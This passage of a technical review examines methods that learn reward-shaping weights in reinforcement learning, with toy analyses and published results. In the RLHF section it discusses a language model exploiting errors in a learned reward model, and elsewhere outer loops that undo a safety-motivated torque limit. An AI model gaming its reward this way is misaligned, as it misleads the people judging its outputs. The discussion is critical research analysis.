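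The test shows that an outer loop can learn useful weights that vary by state in at least one task, but the task made this easy. The lean that separated good advice from bad was one of only four numbers describing the state, and an agent would normally encounter both good and bad advice many times in an episode. The result may not carry over to a robot with hundreds of sensor readings, or to bad advice in a room that the agent rarely enters.

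### What removing ROSA's switch changed

When Mguni and colleagues removed ROSA's switch, the agent needed almost 50,000 extra steps in a maze. This doesn't show that the weight needs to depend on the state, because the Shaper's policy for choosing a level still took the state as its input, so the test did not compare state-dependent shaping with uniform shaping.

Mguni and colleagues attribute the gain to the Shaper having to learn what reward to add in fewer states, and they expect a larger gain in more complex environments. If this explanation is right, the result agrees with that of the single-weight baseline, because both methods improved when the outer learner had less to learn.

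There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The target was an average return of 0.5, which an agent could reach by always going to the maze's easier goal. The paper also reports that the Shaper had only one possible level in the experiments. If that was true here and the level was 1, the version without a switch would have added only a small, constant penalty at every step, as in LIGS. The test would then have compared the version with a switch to one with no guidance.

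In another maze, Mguni and colleagues found that the best places for shaping depended on the learner. When they made the Controller act more randomly, so that it could move towards the worse goal by chance, the Shaper counteracted this by adding large rewards at the starting point and just below it. A map of weights that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same agent later in training.

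### Finding the agent's mistakes

Another way to locate the trouble is to look for the states where the agent chooses badly. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, begin with an agent that has stopped improving and record its behaviour. For each state and action in the record, they compute

l(s,a) = max Q(s,a') − Q(s,a)

where the maximum is over all actions a' in that state, and Q is the expected true return from taking an action and then following the agent's policy. If l is positive, the agent passed up a better action. Liu and Zhu call such state-action pairs "misleading", but they mean the agent's mistakes, which may have nothing to do with a designer's shaping.

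The method uses these mistakes in two ways. It lists the pairs with the largest gaps and limits how often a new policy may visit them. It also works out a reward r̂ for which the old agent's behaviour would have been optimal, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The new policy then trains on

r + θ(s,a)(r − r̂)

and an outer loop adjusts θ to increase the true return. The function θ acts as a shaping weight, with r − r̂ in place of a designer's advice.

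Liu and Zhu tested the two parts separately on simulated robots that received their reward only once every 20 steps. The table gives average returns over five runs, starting with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that trained the original agent:

| Task | SAC | Limit on mistakes only | Learned shaping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 422 | 696 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 210 | 289 | 318 |
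| Walker2d | 135 | 176 | 211 | 243 |
| Ant | 68 | 75 | 88 | 106 |

Most of the improvement came from the shaping. Liu and Zhu say this is because shaping changes the reward everywhere, while the limit may help only near the listed mistakes.

Liu and Zhu also tried learning a shaping reward without r − r̂, and the returns were lower on all four tasks (for example, 611 instead of 696 on HalfCheetah). This experiment resembles the fully learned baseline that the reviewer requested for BiPaRS but never got. In Liu and Zhu's setting, starting from an informative signal helped.

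A designer could adapt the idea to bad advice by computing the same gaps for an agent trained with shaping, then lowering the weight wherever the advice favours an action with a large gap. But this would not detect the loop in the corridor. The looping agent never reaches the goal, and if it took a step towards the goal, it would then turn back to collect the bonus. Every action in its record therefore has a true value of zero, so every gap in the record is also zero. The only positive gap is in the cell next to the goal, which the agent never visits.

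### One weight for each part of the reward

Sometimes one term of the shaping reward is harmful in every state. In *InterReal*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each term while training a humanoid robot to pick up and push boxes by imitating recorded motions. The reward has many terms, covering things such as joint positions, the position of the box and the contact between robot and box. A second learner chooses a set of weights, and PPO trains the robot with those weights for a fixed number of rounds. The second learner's reward depends on how the errors in tracking the joints, body parts and box have changed.

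The robot succeeded in 96.4% of simulated attempts at picking up the box and 87.5% at pushing it. An adapted version of an earlier method with fixed weights succeeded in 84.7% and 79.1%. Liang and colleagues credit the improvement to both the learned weights and extra training motions in which they had moved the box, so we can't tell from these results how much the weights alone contributed.

Another test varied δ, the minimum value of a factor that multiplies the learned weights. On the picking task, tracking was best with δ at 0.1 and worst with δ at 0. Liang and colleagues describe setting δ to 0 as removing the reward learner, but in their printed formula it makes every reward weight zero early in training. That is a much greater handicap than keeping the initial weights, so this test may exaggerate the benefit of learning the weights.

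In Lee and colleagues' study, two student-written cabinet rewards had distance terms with the wrong sign. Separate weights for each term would suit these rewards, because a single negative weight on the distance term could correct the mistake in every state. HEPO's multiplier could not reduce the distance term without also reducing the useful terms.

### When state dependence should pay

Weights that vary by state help most when good and bad advice are both common. Suppose the two-action task had many states and the bonus was on the wrong action in only a tenth of them. A single weight of 0.49 would keep A ahead everywhere and nearly double its lead in the rest. A weight function could do better, but the gain might not justify the extra learning.

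The agent's observations must also contain something that distinguishes helpful shaping rewards from harmful ones. If the designer knows what that is, the weight may not need to be learned. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot to balance while driving around obstacles. They set the weight on the balance reward by hand, from 0 when the robot is upright to 0.5 at a tilt of 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, and gave the remaining weight to navigation. The robot reached its goal in 98% of simulated runs on a fixed map and 95% on a harder, random one.

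Huang and colleagues measured the gradients of the two rewards during training to justify a weight that varies with tilt. The balance gradient was 36 times as large as the navigation gradient in updates with a low average tilt, but 1.2 to 1.3 times as large in the other updates, so no fixed weight could correct for both. But the low-tilt updates may have come mostly from late in training, when the robot had learned to balance, so a weight that changed over the course of training might have worked as well. Bahrpeyma treats variation between states and revision during training as separate properties of a shaping method, and this experiment doesn't fully separate them.

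Finally, the outer loop needs enough true reward from each region to evaluate the advice there. Liang and colleagues' robot gets tracking errors throughout a motion, which makes it relatively easy to compare weights. With a sparse reward, an agent may collect thousands of steps in a region without learning whether the advice there helps. A designer could then use just a few weights, splitting the states by whichever feature seems most likely to matter. For the cart-pole test with mixed advice, two weights would have been enough, one for each direction of lean.

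## Whether the outer loop can detect bad shaping in time

Designers add shaping when the true reward is too rare to learn from. But an outer loop can correct the shaping weights only by measuring true reward, so it has the least evidence in the tasks that most need shaping. Misleading shaping makes true reward even rarer by drawing the agent away from the states where it occurs.

In the two-action task, with a weight of 1 and an agent that picks A, the better action, half the time, the one-step derivative of the true return was about −0.123. If the agent picks A only 1% of the time, the derivative is about −0.0002, some 600 times smaller. When a policy is nearly certain, changing the weight barely moves it, and moving it slightly barely changes its true return. Both effects are proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, so the derivative is proportional to the square of p(1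 − p).

### A race between the policy and the weight

While the outer loop gathers evidence, the policy keeps getting worse. Suppose that both loops have exact gradients, the outer step size is 1 and the policy takes small steps. Up to a common factor, p then changes at a rate of −p²(1 − p)²(2z − 1) and z at a rate of −2p²(1 − p)². Dividing one rate by the other shows that

z² − z − 2p

stays constant during training. If z starts at 1, it reaches 0.5, the point where the policy turns back towards A, only after p has dropped by 0.125. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 therefore turns around at 0.375, but one that starts below 0.125 never does. From p = 0.01, the weight settles at about 0.98 and the agent drifts towards always picking B. With the weight fixed at 0, the same agent would be picking A half the time after a little over 100 steps of size 1.

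A larger outer step lowers the threshold. Hu and colleagues multiplied their outer learning rate by 50 for the reversed and random tests, which would lower the threshold from 12.5% to 0.25%. They also used the Adam optimiser, so even a weak but steady derivative could have moved the weight.

Rescaling can't help if the samples contain no evidence. An agent that picks A 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never picking it in 100 episodes. Every true return in such a batch is zero, so a gradient estimate based on those returns is also zero. This agent needs about 9,900 episodes to reduce the standard error of the basic policy-gradient estimate to a tenth of the gradient, compared with 100 for an agent that picks A half the time.

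The successes against reversed advice came under easier conditions. In both cart-pole tests, dropping the pole reduced the true return, so a misled agent received evidence of its mistake in every episode. Gupta and colleagues' MountainCar task had a sparse reward, but even agents trained on the plain sum reached the top in most episodes. The grid world with the central bonus was a harder test for BARFI because an agent that circles the bonus earns no true reward.

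### Errors that remain once true reward arrives

A one-step derivative can favour advice that helps at first but does harm later. Suppose the task has a third action, C, with a true reward of 0.5, and the designer gives a bonus of 1 to C alone. The agent has a separate parameter for each action and currently picks A 1% of the time, C 10% and B 89%. Its average true return is 0.06, so moving towards C improves the next policy. The one-step derivative is about 0.009, and the outer loop raises the weight. But any weight above 0.5 gives C a higher shaped reward than A, and an agent trained to the end would then earn 0.5 instead of the 1 it could get from A. Once the agent picks C 98% of the time and the other two 1% each, the derivative is zero, so the outer loop doesn't lower the weight.

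The implicit gradient accounts for the end of training, but its formula holds only once training has settled. In the two-action task with z at 1 and a penalty of 0.005θ² on the policy parameter, the correct derivative is about −0.05. If the outer loop applies the formula too early, while the agent still picks A 80% of the time, the stiffness K is −0.086 and the formula gives about +0.6, so the outer loop would raise the weight on bad advice.

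BARFI would avoid this mistake because it never computes the full inverse. With η = 1, the six terms of its series give −0.38, which has the right sign. More terms would not bring the result closer to the correct value, because the series diverges when K is negative.

The critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, can also delay the evidence. Many critics bootstrap, meaning they update each state's value towards the estimated value of the next state. In the corridor, a critic that makes one such update after each move learns only about the final move when the agent first reaches the goal. Its estimate of the true value of the halfway cell, four moves from the goal, can't start to rise until the fourth success. Until then, an outer loop that relies on this critic has no evidence that moving on from the halfway cell is worthwhile. The inner loop's critic has a further problem because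 every change in the weights also changes the reward it has to predict.

Algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, can keep using an old weight after the outer loop has changed it. Suppose the weight on B's bonus drops from 1 to 0.4. B should now be worth 0.8, less than A's value of 1. But if half of the stored rewards for B have the old value of 2, their average is 1.4 and the agent keeps preferring B. New experience would have to replace five-sixths of B's stored rewards before the preference changed.

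Storing r and f separately solves this, because the agent can recompute their weighted sum whenever it reuses a step. But the stored states and actions still come from older policies, so they may provide little information about the policy the outer loop is evaluating.

### Restarting the search for weights

Even an accurate outer gradient can lead to poor weights if the true return has several peaks. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, with around 100 random sets of weights and found many local peaks in the success rate. Training results vary from run to run, so some of these peaks may be noise.

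Their method, MORSE (Multi-Objective Reward Shaping with Exploration), combines BARFI's implicit gradient with occasional jumps to new weights. The designer supplies several shaping rewards and a test for success, and the true reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, and the outer loop adjusts the weights by gradient steps.
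2. At longer intervals, the algorithm checks whether the success rate has improved by more than a set threshold.
3. If it has not, the algorithm jumps to new weights with probability 1 − P, where P is the success rate.
4. To choose the new weights, it draws random candidates and favours those least like the weights it has already tried.
5. It then resets the policy network and the last layer of the critic, and training resumes.

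MORSE measures how new a candidate is with a pair of networks, as one version of ROSA does, but the networks take weights as input instead of states. The third step handles the case where no episode succeeds. The outer gradient then provides no information, but P is also zero, so the algorithm is certain to jump. However, it can't distinguish bad weights from an agent that just needs more training.

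Xie and colleagues first tested restarting on a difficult version of cart-pole, where the agent earned a true reward of 100 only for surviving all 100 steps. Two shaping rewards encouraged it to survive and to move right. A third was misleading, as it penalised the agent whenever its action matched that of a controller trying to stabilise the pole. Over ten runs, the implicit gradient alone reached a success rate of 30%, and resetting the weights after every five gradient updates raised this to 50%. But the best fixed weights found by grid search also reached about 50%.

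They then tested the search by itself, without any reinforcement learning. The algorithm had 100 steps to find the highest point of a surface defined by two weights, and the surfaces had a maximum height of 1. The table gives the average height reached:

| Search method | Surface with sharp spikes | Smooth polynomial | Random neural network | All surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
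| Gradient with jumps at fixed intervals | 0.102 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.496 |
| MORSE with randomly chosen jumps | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 |
| MORSE | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 |

Most of the benefit came from jumping only when performance was poor. Jumping at fixed intervals was worse than never jumping, because it kept moving the search away from good weights. Favouring new candidates raised the overall average from 0.840 to 0.873, a small gain given standard deviations of about 0.3.

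In the main experiments, MORSE trained simulated robots on eight tasks with between two and nine reward terms. Over eight runs per task, it did better than the implicit gradient alone and about as well as agents with expert-tuned weights. The three tasks in the MuJoCo simulator had an easy version, with weights between 0 and 1, and a hard version, with weights between −1 and 1. The implicit gradient did much worse on the hard versions, while MORSE's performance stayed stable. A negative starting weight makes a useful reward term misleading, so these results are indirect evidence that an outer gradient often fails to correct a bad start.

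Xie and colleagues also replaced the implicit gradient with a meta-gradient like Hu and colleagues', without the jumps, and got similar results on the hard tasks. They suggest that both versions got stuck in local peaks. If so, improving the starting point may help more than improving the derivative.

These results don't show that MORSE can handle advice that is wrong throughout. The robot tasks used the shaping terms that came with the benchmarks, so a good combination existed. The researchers also set the success thresholds from the measured behaviour of a policy trained with the expert weights.

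There are also few jumps. A four-legged robot with nine reward terms trained for 5,000 rounds, and its weights could jump once every 250 rounds, which allows about 20 attempts in a nine-dimensional space. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that problems with very many weights remain difficult, and they recommend narrowing the range of weights in advance. Using a separate set of weights for each region of states would make the space far larger.

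The interval between jumps also had a large effect on performance. The algorithm abandons good weights before the agent has learned to use them if the interval is too short, and tries too few weights if it is too long. Xie and colleagues advise letting the inner loop converge before each outer update, slowing the outer updates early in training, and skipping an update if the series for the implicit gradient diverges. This makes the gradients more reliable but lets misleading shaping rewards influence the agent for longer. MORSE limits the lasting damage by resetting the policy when it jumps.

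### What the convergence theorems assume

Recent theoretical work offers faster convergence, but under conditions that leave out much of this difficulty. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, list reward shaping as an application and compare six algorithms. Let ε be the largest acceptable average squared size of the outer gradient. With sampled data, the number of outer updates their method needs grows roughly as ε^(−1.5), while an earlier method's grows as ε^(−2). Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of updates by about 2.8 instead of 4. Their method also avoids second derivatives.

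The proofs require the inner loop to have a permanent bonus for randomness, and the rewards to be bounded and change smoothly with the weights. At every outer update, the policy must also be close to the best one for the current weights. The analysis represents the policy as a table with an entry for every state and action.

A weight network with bounded outputs can satisfy the smoothness condition, but deep policies generally do not meet the other conditions. A finite table cannot list a robot's continuous sensor readings. BARFI's 15 inner updates per round in the grid world may be too few to bring the policy close to the best one. Xie and colleagues set the bonus for randomness to zero in their MuJoCo experiments.

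The theorem also limits the outer step size, in inverse proportion to a bound on how quickly the outer gradient can change. That bound includes a term that grows as 1/(τ(1 − γ)²), where τ is the strength of the bonus and γ is the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, this is 10,000/τ. The permitted steps may therefore be too small to correct a bad weight within a normal training budget.

Like Zeng and colleagues' theorem, this one allows the outer loop to stop at a bad weight even when every assumption holds. In the two-action task with τ = 0.1 and z = 1, the fully trained agent picks A, the correct action, only about once in 22,000 episodes. The derivative of its true return is about −0.0009, and its square is less than one millionth. An algorithm with ε set to one millionth could therefore stop there and satisfy the theorem.

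Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on learning rewards from preferences between pairs of behaviours, in Atari games and on simulated robots. These experiments support the method for that problem but don't test how it responds to misleading shaping.

### Which guarantees survive in deep reinforcement learning

Potential-based shaping has a stronger theorem, but deep reinforcement learning can also break its conditions. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey examined what happens to the guarantee when a potential changes during training and the agent uses replay, bootstrapped critics or normalised rewards.

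With a replay buffer, policy invariance depends on how the agent updates stored rewards. Suppose an agent moved between two states that both had a potential of 5, with γ at 0.9. The shaping reward was 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If both potentials later rise to 10 but the agent updates only the second state's potential in the stored reward, that reward becomes 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. This false gain breaks the cancellation that policy invariance relies on. Updating both potentials gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which is a valid shaping reward for the new potential.

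Bahrpeyma points out that the critic lacks a stable target even when the bookkeeping is correct. Keeping both original potentials preserves the reward the agent received, but the buffer mixes rewards from different stages of training. Recomputing everything with the latest potential makes the buffer consistent only until the potential changes again. Bahrpeyma could not confirm from the published description the guarantee claimed for a 2026 method that learns potentials from a vision-language model and recomputes stored rewards.

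PPO and other methods that learn only from recent experience avoid the replay problem, but their critics still have to track a changing reward. For potentials that come from the agent's own value estimates, the survey found convergence results when the values are stored in a table, but no general conditions for stability with neural networks, bootstrapping and replay. Bahrpeyma suggests updating such a potential more slowly than the critic, as an unproven precaution.

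Reward normalisation can change the size of the shaping relative to the true reward, and Bahrpeyma advises monitoring the two separately. BiPaRS and BARFI do not guarantee policy invariance in the first place, but transforming the combined reward can still remove information that their outer loops use to detect bad shaping. In the two-action task, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would make A and B both worth 1 for every weight above 0.5. A small change to a weight of 1 would then have no effect on the policy, so the derivative would be zero and the outer loop would not change the weight.

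### What the methods cost

The main costs differ in kind, and they are easier to compare side by side. In the table, m is the number of parameters in the weight function, n the number in the policy and N the number of samples:

| Method | What it learns besides the main policy | Main extra computation | What the designer has to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS, explicit mapping | Weights and a second set of value estimates | Grows with m | Outer learning rate |
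| BiPaRS, one-step meta-gradient | The same | Grows with N(n + m) | Outer learning rate |
| BiPaRS, incremental meta-gradient | The same, plus a table of n × m derivatives | Up to Nn³ | Outer learning rate and whether to drop the second-order term |
| BARFI | The blend of rewards and the discount rate | Several Hessian-vector products per outer update | 14 settings in the grid world |
| MORSE | Weights and a network that measures novelty | Implicit gradients, and retraining after each jump | Intervals between gradient updates and between jumps |
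| ROSA | Two more policies | PPO updates for both | Switching cost |
| HEPO | One more policy | PPO updates for a second policy | Starting value and step size of the multiplier |
| PIES | A second set of values | Ordinary value updates | Length of the fade |

Collecting experience can be a greater burden than computation. BiPaRS needs a second batch of experience in each round, while HEPO reduces the extra experience its second policy needs by sharing data between its two policies. MORSE discards the policy whenever it jumps, so the experience used to train that policy only helps choose the weights.

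Bahrpeyma rates the overhead of bilevel methods as high, but this rating is qualitative. The overhead can be modest in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues report that each of their runs took less than an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

Tuning can multiply these requirements. On the hard MuJoCo tasks, MORSE was fairly insensitive to outer learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, probably because the researchers clipped both the weights and the gradients. BiPaRS may be more sensitive, since Hu and colleagues raised the rate fiftyfold for bad advice. Bahrpeyma recommends giving every method in a comparison a similar tuning budget, because otherwise an adaptive method may win just by having had more attempts.

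### When to try fixed weights instead

For a single shaping reward with one weight for all states, trying several fixed weights is probably the better first step. A designer could train agents with weights of −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 and compare their true returns. With five runs per weight, this takes 20 ordinary training runs, which can all run in parallel. Tuning BiPaRS with four outer learning rates and five runs each also takes 20 runs, and each one requires more computation.

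Testing fixed weights also avoids the risk that the policy learns from bad advice before an outer loop corrects the weight, because the agent with a weight of 0 never trains on that advice. Its results also show whether the task needs shaping at all. In the sparse cart-pole test, the best fixed weights did as well as the gradient method with resets. Xie and colleagues don't report how many settings the grid search tried, so we can't compare how much compute the two methods used.

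The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of weights. Nine reward terms with three possible weights each give 19,683 combinations, and separate weights for different regions of states would add many more. Learning the weights is easier to justify in such cases, as long as the agent earns true reward often enough to compare them.

A designer can sometimes make true reward more frequent by learning the weights on an easier version of the task. Xie and colleagues ran MORSE eight times on a simulated quadcopter, varying only the target position. They then used the resulting weights to train new agents while also randomly varying the quadcopter's mass and starting pose. These agents did about as well as agents trained with the expert's reward. This approach depends on the same shaping being useful in both versions. The designer can check this by training another agent on the harder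 version without shaping, if that agent can earn any reward there.

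## When the reward used as the judge leaves something out

Suppose action A in the two-action task wears out the robot's motor. The designer knows this and gives B its bonus of 2 to protect the motor, but the true reward is still 1 for A and 0 for B. The one-step derivative at a weight of 1 is still about −0.123, because the formula contains only the true reward, the shaping reward and the policy. So the outer loop lowers the weight just as it did when the bonus was a mistake. If the weight can go below zero, the agent is eventually penalized for choosing B, the action that protects the motor.

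Every method that uses the true return to set the weights will reduce the weight of a shaping term that lowers the measured return, whether the term was an error or a safeguard against something the true reward omits. HEPO's constraint doesn't prevent this, because it sets a minimum for the same true reward.

One reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper argued that designers work hard to match the true reward to their goals, which is probably right for a game with a score but less so for robots. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes the standard reward for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. It combines a reward for forward speed with a bonus for staying alive and penalties for using energy and hitting the floor hard. Somebody has to find the coefficient for each term by trial and error. The "true" reward therefore already mixes a goal with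 some hints, and an outer loop takes all of it as given.

### The torque experiment

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on a shaping reward that had started out as a safeguard. Tessler and colleagues wanted to make robots' motors last longer, so they limited the average torque (turning force) at the joints to 25%. Hu and colleagues turned this limit into a reward:

f(s,a) = w (0.25 − average size of the torques in a)

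The constant w brings f to roughly the scale of the true reward early in training. The value of w ranges from 10 for Walker2d to 100 for HalfCheetah.

An agent that uses 24% torque satisfies the limit as fully as one that uses 5%, but f keeps increasing as the torque falls. In HalfCheetah, a robot that applies no torque receives 25 per step from f, or 25,000 over a 1,000-step episode. Tessler and colleagues' agents received about 2,990 per episode there when trained without a torque penalty. So if f is simply added to the reward, the best policy is probably to lie still.

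Hu and colleagues ran the test on Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in the MuJoCo simulator, using each task's standard reward as the true reward. They trained agents with PPO for 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million in Walker2d, and averaged the results over 10 runs with different random seeds. Every 4,000 steps, they ran 20 evaluation episodes and recorded the true reward and the torque. The baselines were plain addition, DPBA and RCPO, which is Tessler and colleagues' own method for enforcing the limit.

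In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS earned far more true reward than the baselines. Explicit mapping did slightly worse than those versions but also beat the baselines. The torque curves were consistent with the reward curves. With BiPaRS, torque fell more slowly in Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and it rose in Hopper and Walker2d. For the meta-gradient versions in Hopper, torque dropped at first and then climbed. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the algorithms tried low torque and then raised it again when that didn't help.

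The rise in torque may have come from negative weights, which the permitted range of −1 to 1 allowed. Weights near zero could also have produced a rise, since Tessler and colleagues' Hopper agents averaged 31.5% torque with no penalty.

A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper objected that the torque limit was intentional, and that the original method sometimes gives a policy with a lower reward because somebody wants the constrained policy. The reviewer wrote that learning to undo the constraint "just gets us back to square one", and that it was unclear what happened to the safety that had motivated the limit.

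Hu and colleagues' paper acknowledges that the term was originally a safety constraint, but says the experiment tests only whether BiPaRS can increase the true reward, especially when the shaping conflicts with it. The design seems to me a fair test of that ability, and the tasks are much harder than cart-pole.

But it can't show that the torque term was bad advice. Someone who had to pay for the motors would consider the same Hopper curves a failure.

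Ranking RCPO by true reward alone is also misleading. RCPO is designed to maximize reward within the torque limit, so the ranking penalizes it for any reward it gives up to stay within that limit.

### What the limit cost

RCPO trains the agent on r − λc, where c is the torque on each step and λ is a learned multiplier, like α in HEPO. If C is the measured average torque, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − 0.25))

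where η is a small step size, so that λ changes more slowly than the policy.

RCPO's multiplier λ is much like a single shaping weight, but RCPO adjusts it according to whether the agent exceeds a set limit. If a Hopper agent uses 31% torque and the limit is 25%, RCPO raises the penalty. BiPaRS instead lowers the weight on the torque term if doing so increases the true reward.

Tessler and colleagues measured what the limit cost in each task:

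| Task | Torque without penalty | Reward without penalty | Torque with RCPO | Reward with RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 24.3% | 606 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 26.7% | 1,547 |

The torque limit barely reduced the reward in Humanoid but cut it by more than half in Hopper. Tessler and colleagues expected some loss, since ruling out high torque may rule out the best policies. In Walker2d, however, the agent with no penalty was already within the limit and received almost six times as much reward as the RCPO agent, so most of that loss must come from the training method, not the limit.

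RCPO also ended slightly above 25% in three of these tasks. Its convergence proof assumes that training can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit. A policy that meets an average limit can still briefly use very high torque.

Fixed penalties did worse, and the same penalty affected tasks differently. A penalty of 0.1 cut HalfCheetah's torque to 13.9% but its reward fell to −0.4, while Humanoid's torque was 28.5% with the same penalty.

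### Advice and requirements

The same torque term could be either advice or a requirement. If a designer adds it because gentle movements seem likely to help a robot learn to walk, it is advice, and the outer loop should reduce its weight if the robot walks better with more force. A designer who wants the motors to last has a requirement, and would accept slower walking to meet it. So it helps to ask before training whether the term should be kept even if it lowers the true return.

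The true return also can't show where a requirement should be set. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) uses five MuJoCo robots, four of them from the table above, with an average torque limit of 0.4 instead of 0.25. If both papers measure torque on the same scale, all of the agents in the table would meet the looser limit without any penalty. The right limit depends on the motors, so data on walking speed can't determine it.

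A designer can include a requirement by adding a penalty for violating it to the true reward. In the two-action task, if the designer subtracts 1.5 from A's true reward for motor wear, A earns −0.5 and B earns 0. The one-step derivative at a weight of 1 then changes from −0.123 to about +0.057, so the outer loop raises the weight on the bonus for B, which is now the better action.

A penalty still lets the agent break the requirement when the reward is high enough, whereas a constraint limits how often it can do so. If the designer allows wear in at most a quarter of episodes, the best policy picks A 25% of the time. An agent trained by BiPaRS on the original true reward would pick A almost always, causing nearly four times the permitted wear, and this would count as a success in the outer loop.

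Some requirements are safer to meet without relying on learning. A controller could cap every torque command at 25%, which would enforce the limit on every step, however badly training went. But it would also forbid short bursts of force that an average limit allows.

The requirement has to apply to the outer loop as well as the inner loop. Suppose the agent trains with the penalty of 1.5 for wear, but the outer loop still maximises the original true return. If another shaping term gives A a bonus of 1, any weight above 0.5 on that term makes A the better choice again. The outer loop will push the weight up, because choosing A more often increases the true return.

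### Judges that are learned from preferences

In language-model training, the judge is often another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to get high scores from the reward model. The scores only estimate what people want, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

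*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, July 2026) presents MeRLa, a method that adds a learned shaping reward, with a weight of 0.3, to the reward model's score. A small network computes the shaping reward from numerical summaries of the prompt and the answer.

The outer signal comes from pairs of preferred and rejected answers in 64 auxiliary tasks. The network learns to make the combined score higher for the preferred answer. Two further terms encourage it to spread the scores out and to stay close to potential-based shaping. Chu describes this as bilevel optimization with reinforcement learning in the inner loop, but the printed algorithm trains and freezes the shaping network before running any reinforcement learning. The shaping therefore can't change if the language model later learns to give a bad answer that scores well.

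Chu tested MeRLa on the language model LLaMA-3-8B, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares answers, the win rate rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. The MATH result is more reassuring, since a model can't raise its accuracy just by writing in a style that another language model rates highly.

Chu checked whether the model was exploiting the reward. Answers became 23% more varied in their wording, and GPT-4 gave higher scores for every quality it judged, including honesty and safety. But a model can exploit a reward in varied wording, and GPT-4 is another learned judge that may miss the same flaws as the reward model. A stronger check would have people compare answers from several stages of training to see whether human ratings keep rising with the reward.

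The paper's guarantee of policy invariance doesn't protect against this, because even if it held exactly, it would preserve the best policy for the reward model, errors included. The guarantee can also fail, because the printed formula doesn't set the potential of a finished answer to zero. Suppose the reward model gives two answers 1.0 and 1.1, their final potentials are 1 and 0, and the prompt's potential is 0. With a weight of 0.3 and no discounting, the totals are 1.3 and 1.1, which reverses the ranking.

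Setting every final potential to zero would restore the guarantee. But every answer to a prompt would then get the same total shaping, so the network could no longer help separate preferred answers from rejected ones, which is what it is mainly trained to do. MeRLa's network therefore seems to work more like a second reward model than like shaping that preserves the optimum.

### Judging by correct answers

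*AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, August 2025) uses a judge that is harder to exploit. The method trains a language model to imitate worked solutions while also rewarding it for correct answers to problems it attempts itself. A weight μ, between 0.05 and 0.95, sets the share of imitation.

Every 20 steps, a one-step meta-gradient adjusts μ to increase the number of correct answers on a separate validation set. If g_v is the direction that improves the validation score, and g_i and g_r are the directions in which imitation and reinforcement learning would move the model, the derivative is proportional to

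g_v · (g_i − g_r)

Imitation gains weight when it agrees with the validation set better than reinforcement learning does. A second rule adjusts μ at every step according to the policy's entropy, or randomness. According to the text, high entropy should increase imitation, but the printed formula has the opposite sign.

The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks from other subjects:

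| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| AMFT with the meta-gradient only | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| AMFT with the entropy rule only | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Full AMFT | 61.3% | 63.3% |

The meta-gradient helped, but on its own it did worse than the simpler entropy rule. He and colleagues say the entropy rule stabilises the noisy meta-gradient. They also warn that a small, noisy or unrepresentative validation set could cause the controller to learn a harmful schedule.

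Checking only final answers still gives full reward to a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number. If lucky shortcuts scored as well as careful solutions, nothing in the reward would lead the outer loop to keep imitating the careful ones beyond the 5% minimum. He and colleagues discuss a few individual solutions and use benchmarks from other subjects to test whether the training carries over, but their main experiments don't test for correct answers with faulty reasoning.

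### Weights that follow a target

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) trains a language model to judge other models' answers. The model writes out a discussion between several imagined evaluators and then gives a verdict. It earns four rewards, for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, efficiency and the right format.

The outer signal, which sets the weights, is how far each reward falls short of a target the researchers chose, such as 0.95 for correct verdicts. There is no separate measure of success. For example, if the average reward for verdicts is 0.75, the gap is 0.2 and the update raises a weight of 5 to 5.35. Once a reward passes its target, its weight falls, but much more slowly than it rises when the reward is below target. Every weight has a lower limit above zero.

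This rule resembles RCPO's multiplier, and both suit requirements because they raise a term's weight until the model meets the requirement. The rule would do harm if the advice were mistaken. Suppose the bonus for B in the two-action task had a target of 0.85, so that the agent should collect it in 85% of episodes. An agent that correctly picked A 90% of the time would fall short by 0.75, and each update would raise the weight on the bad advice by about 26%.

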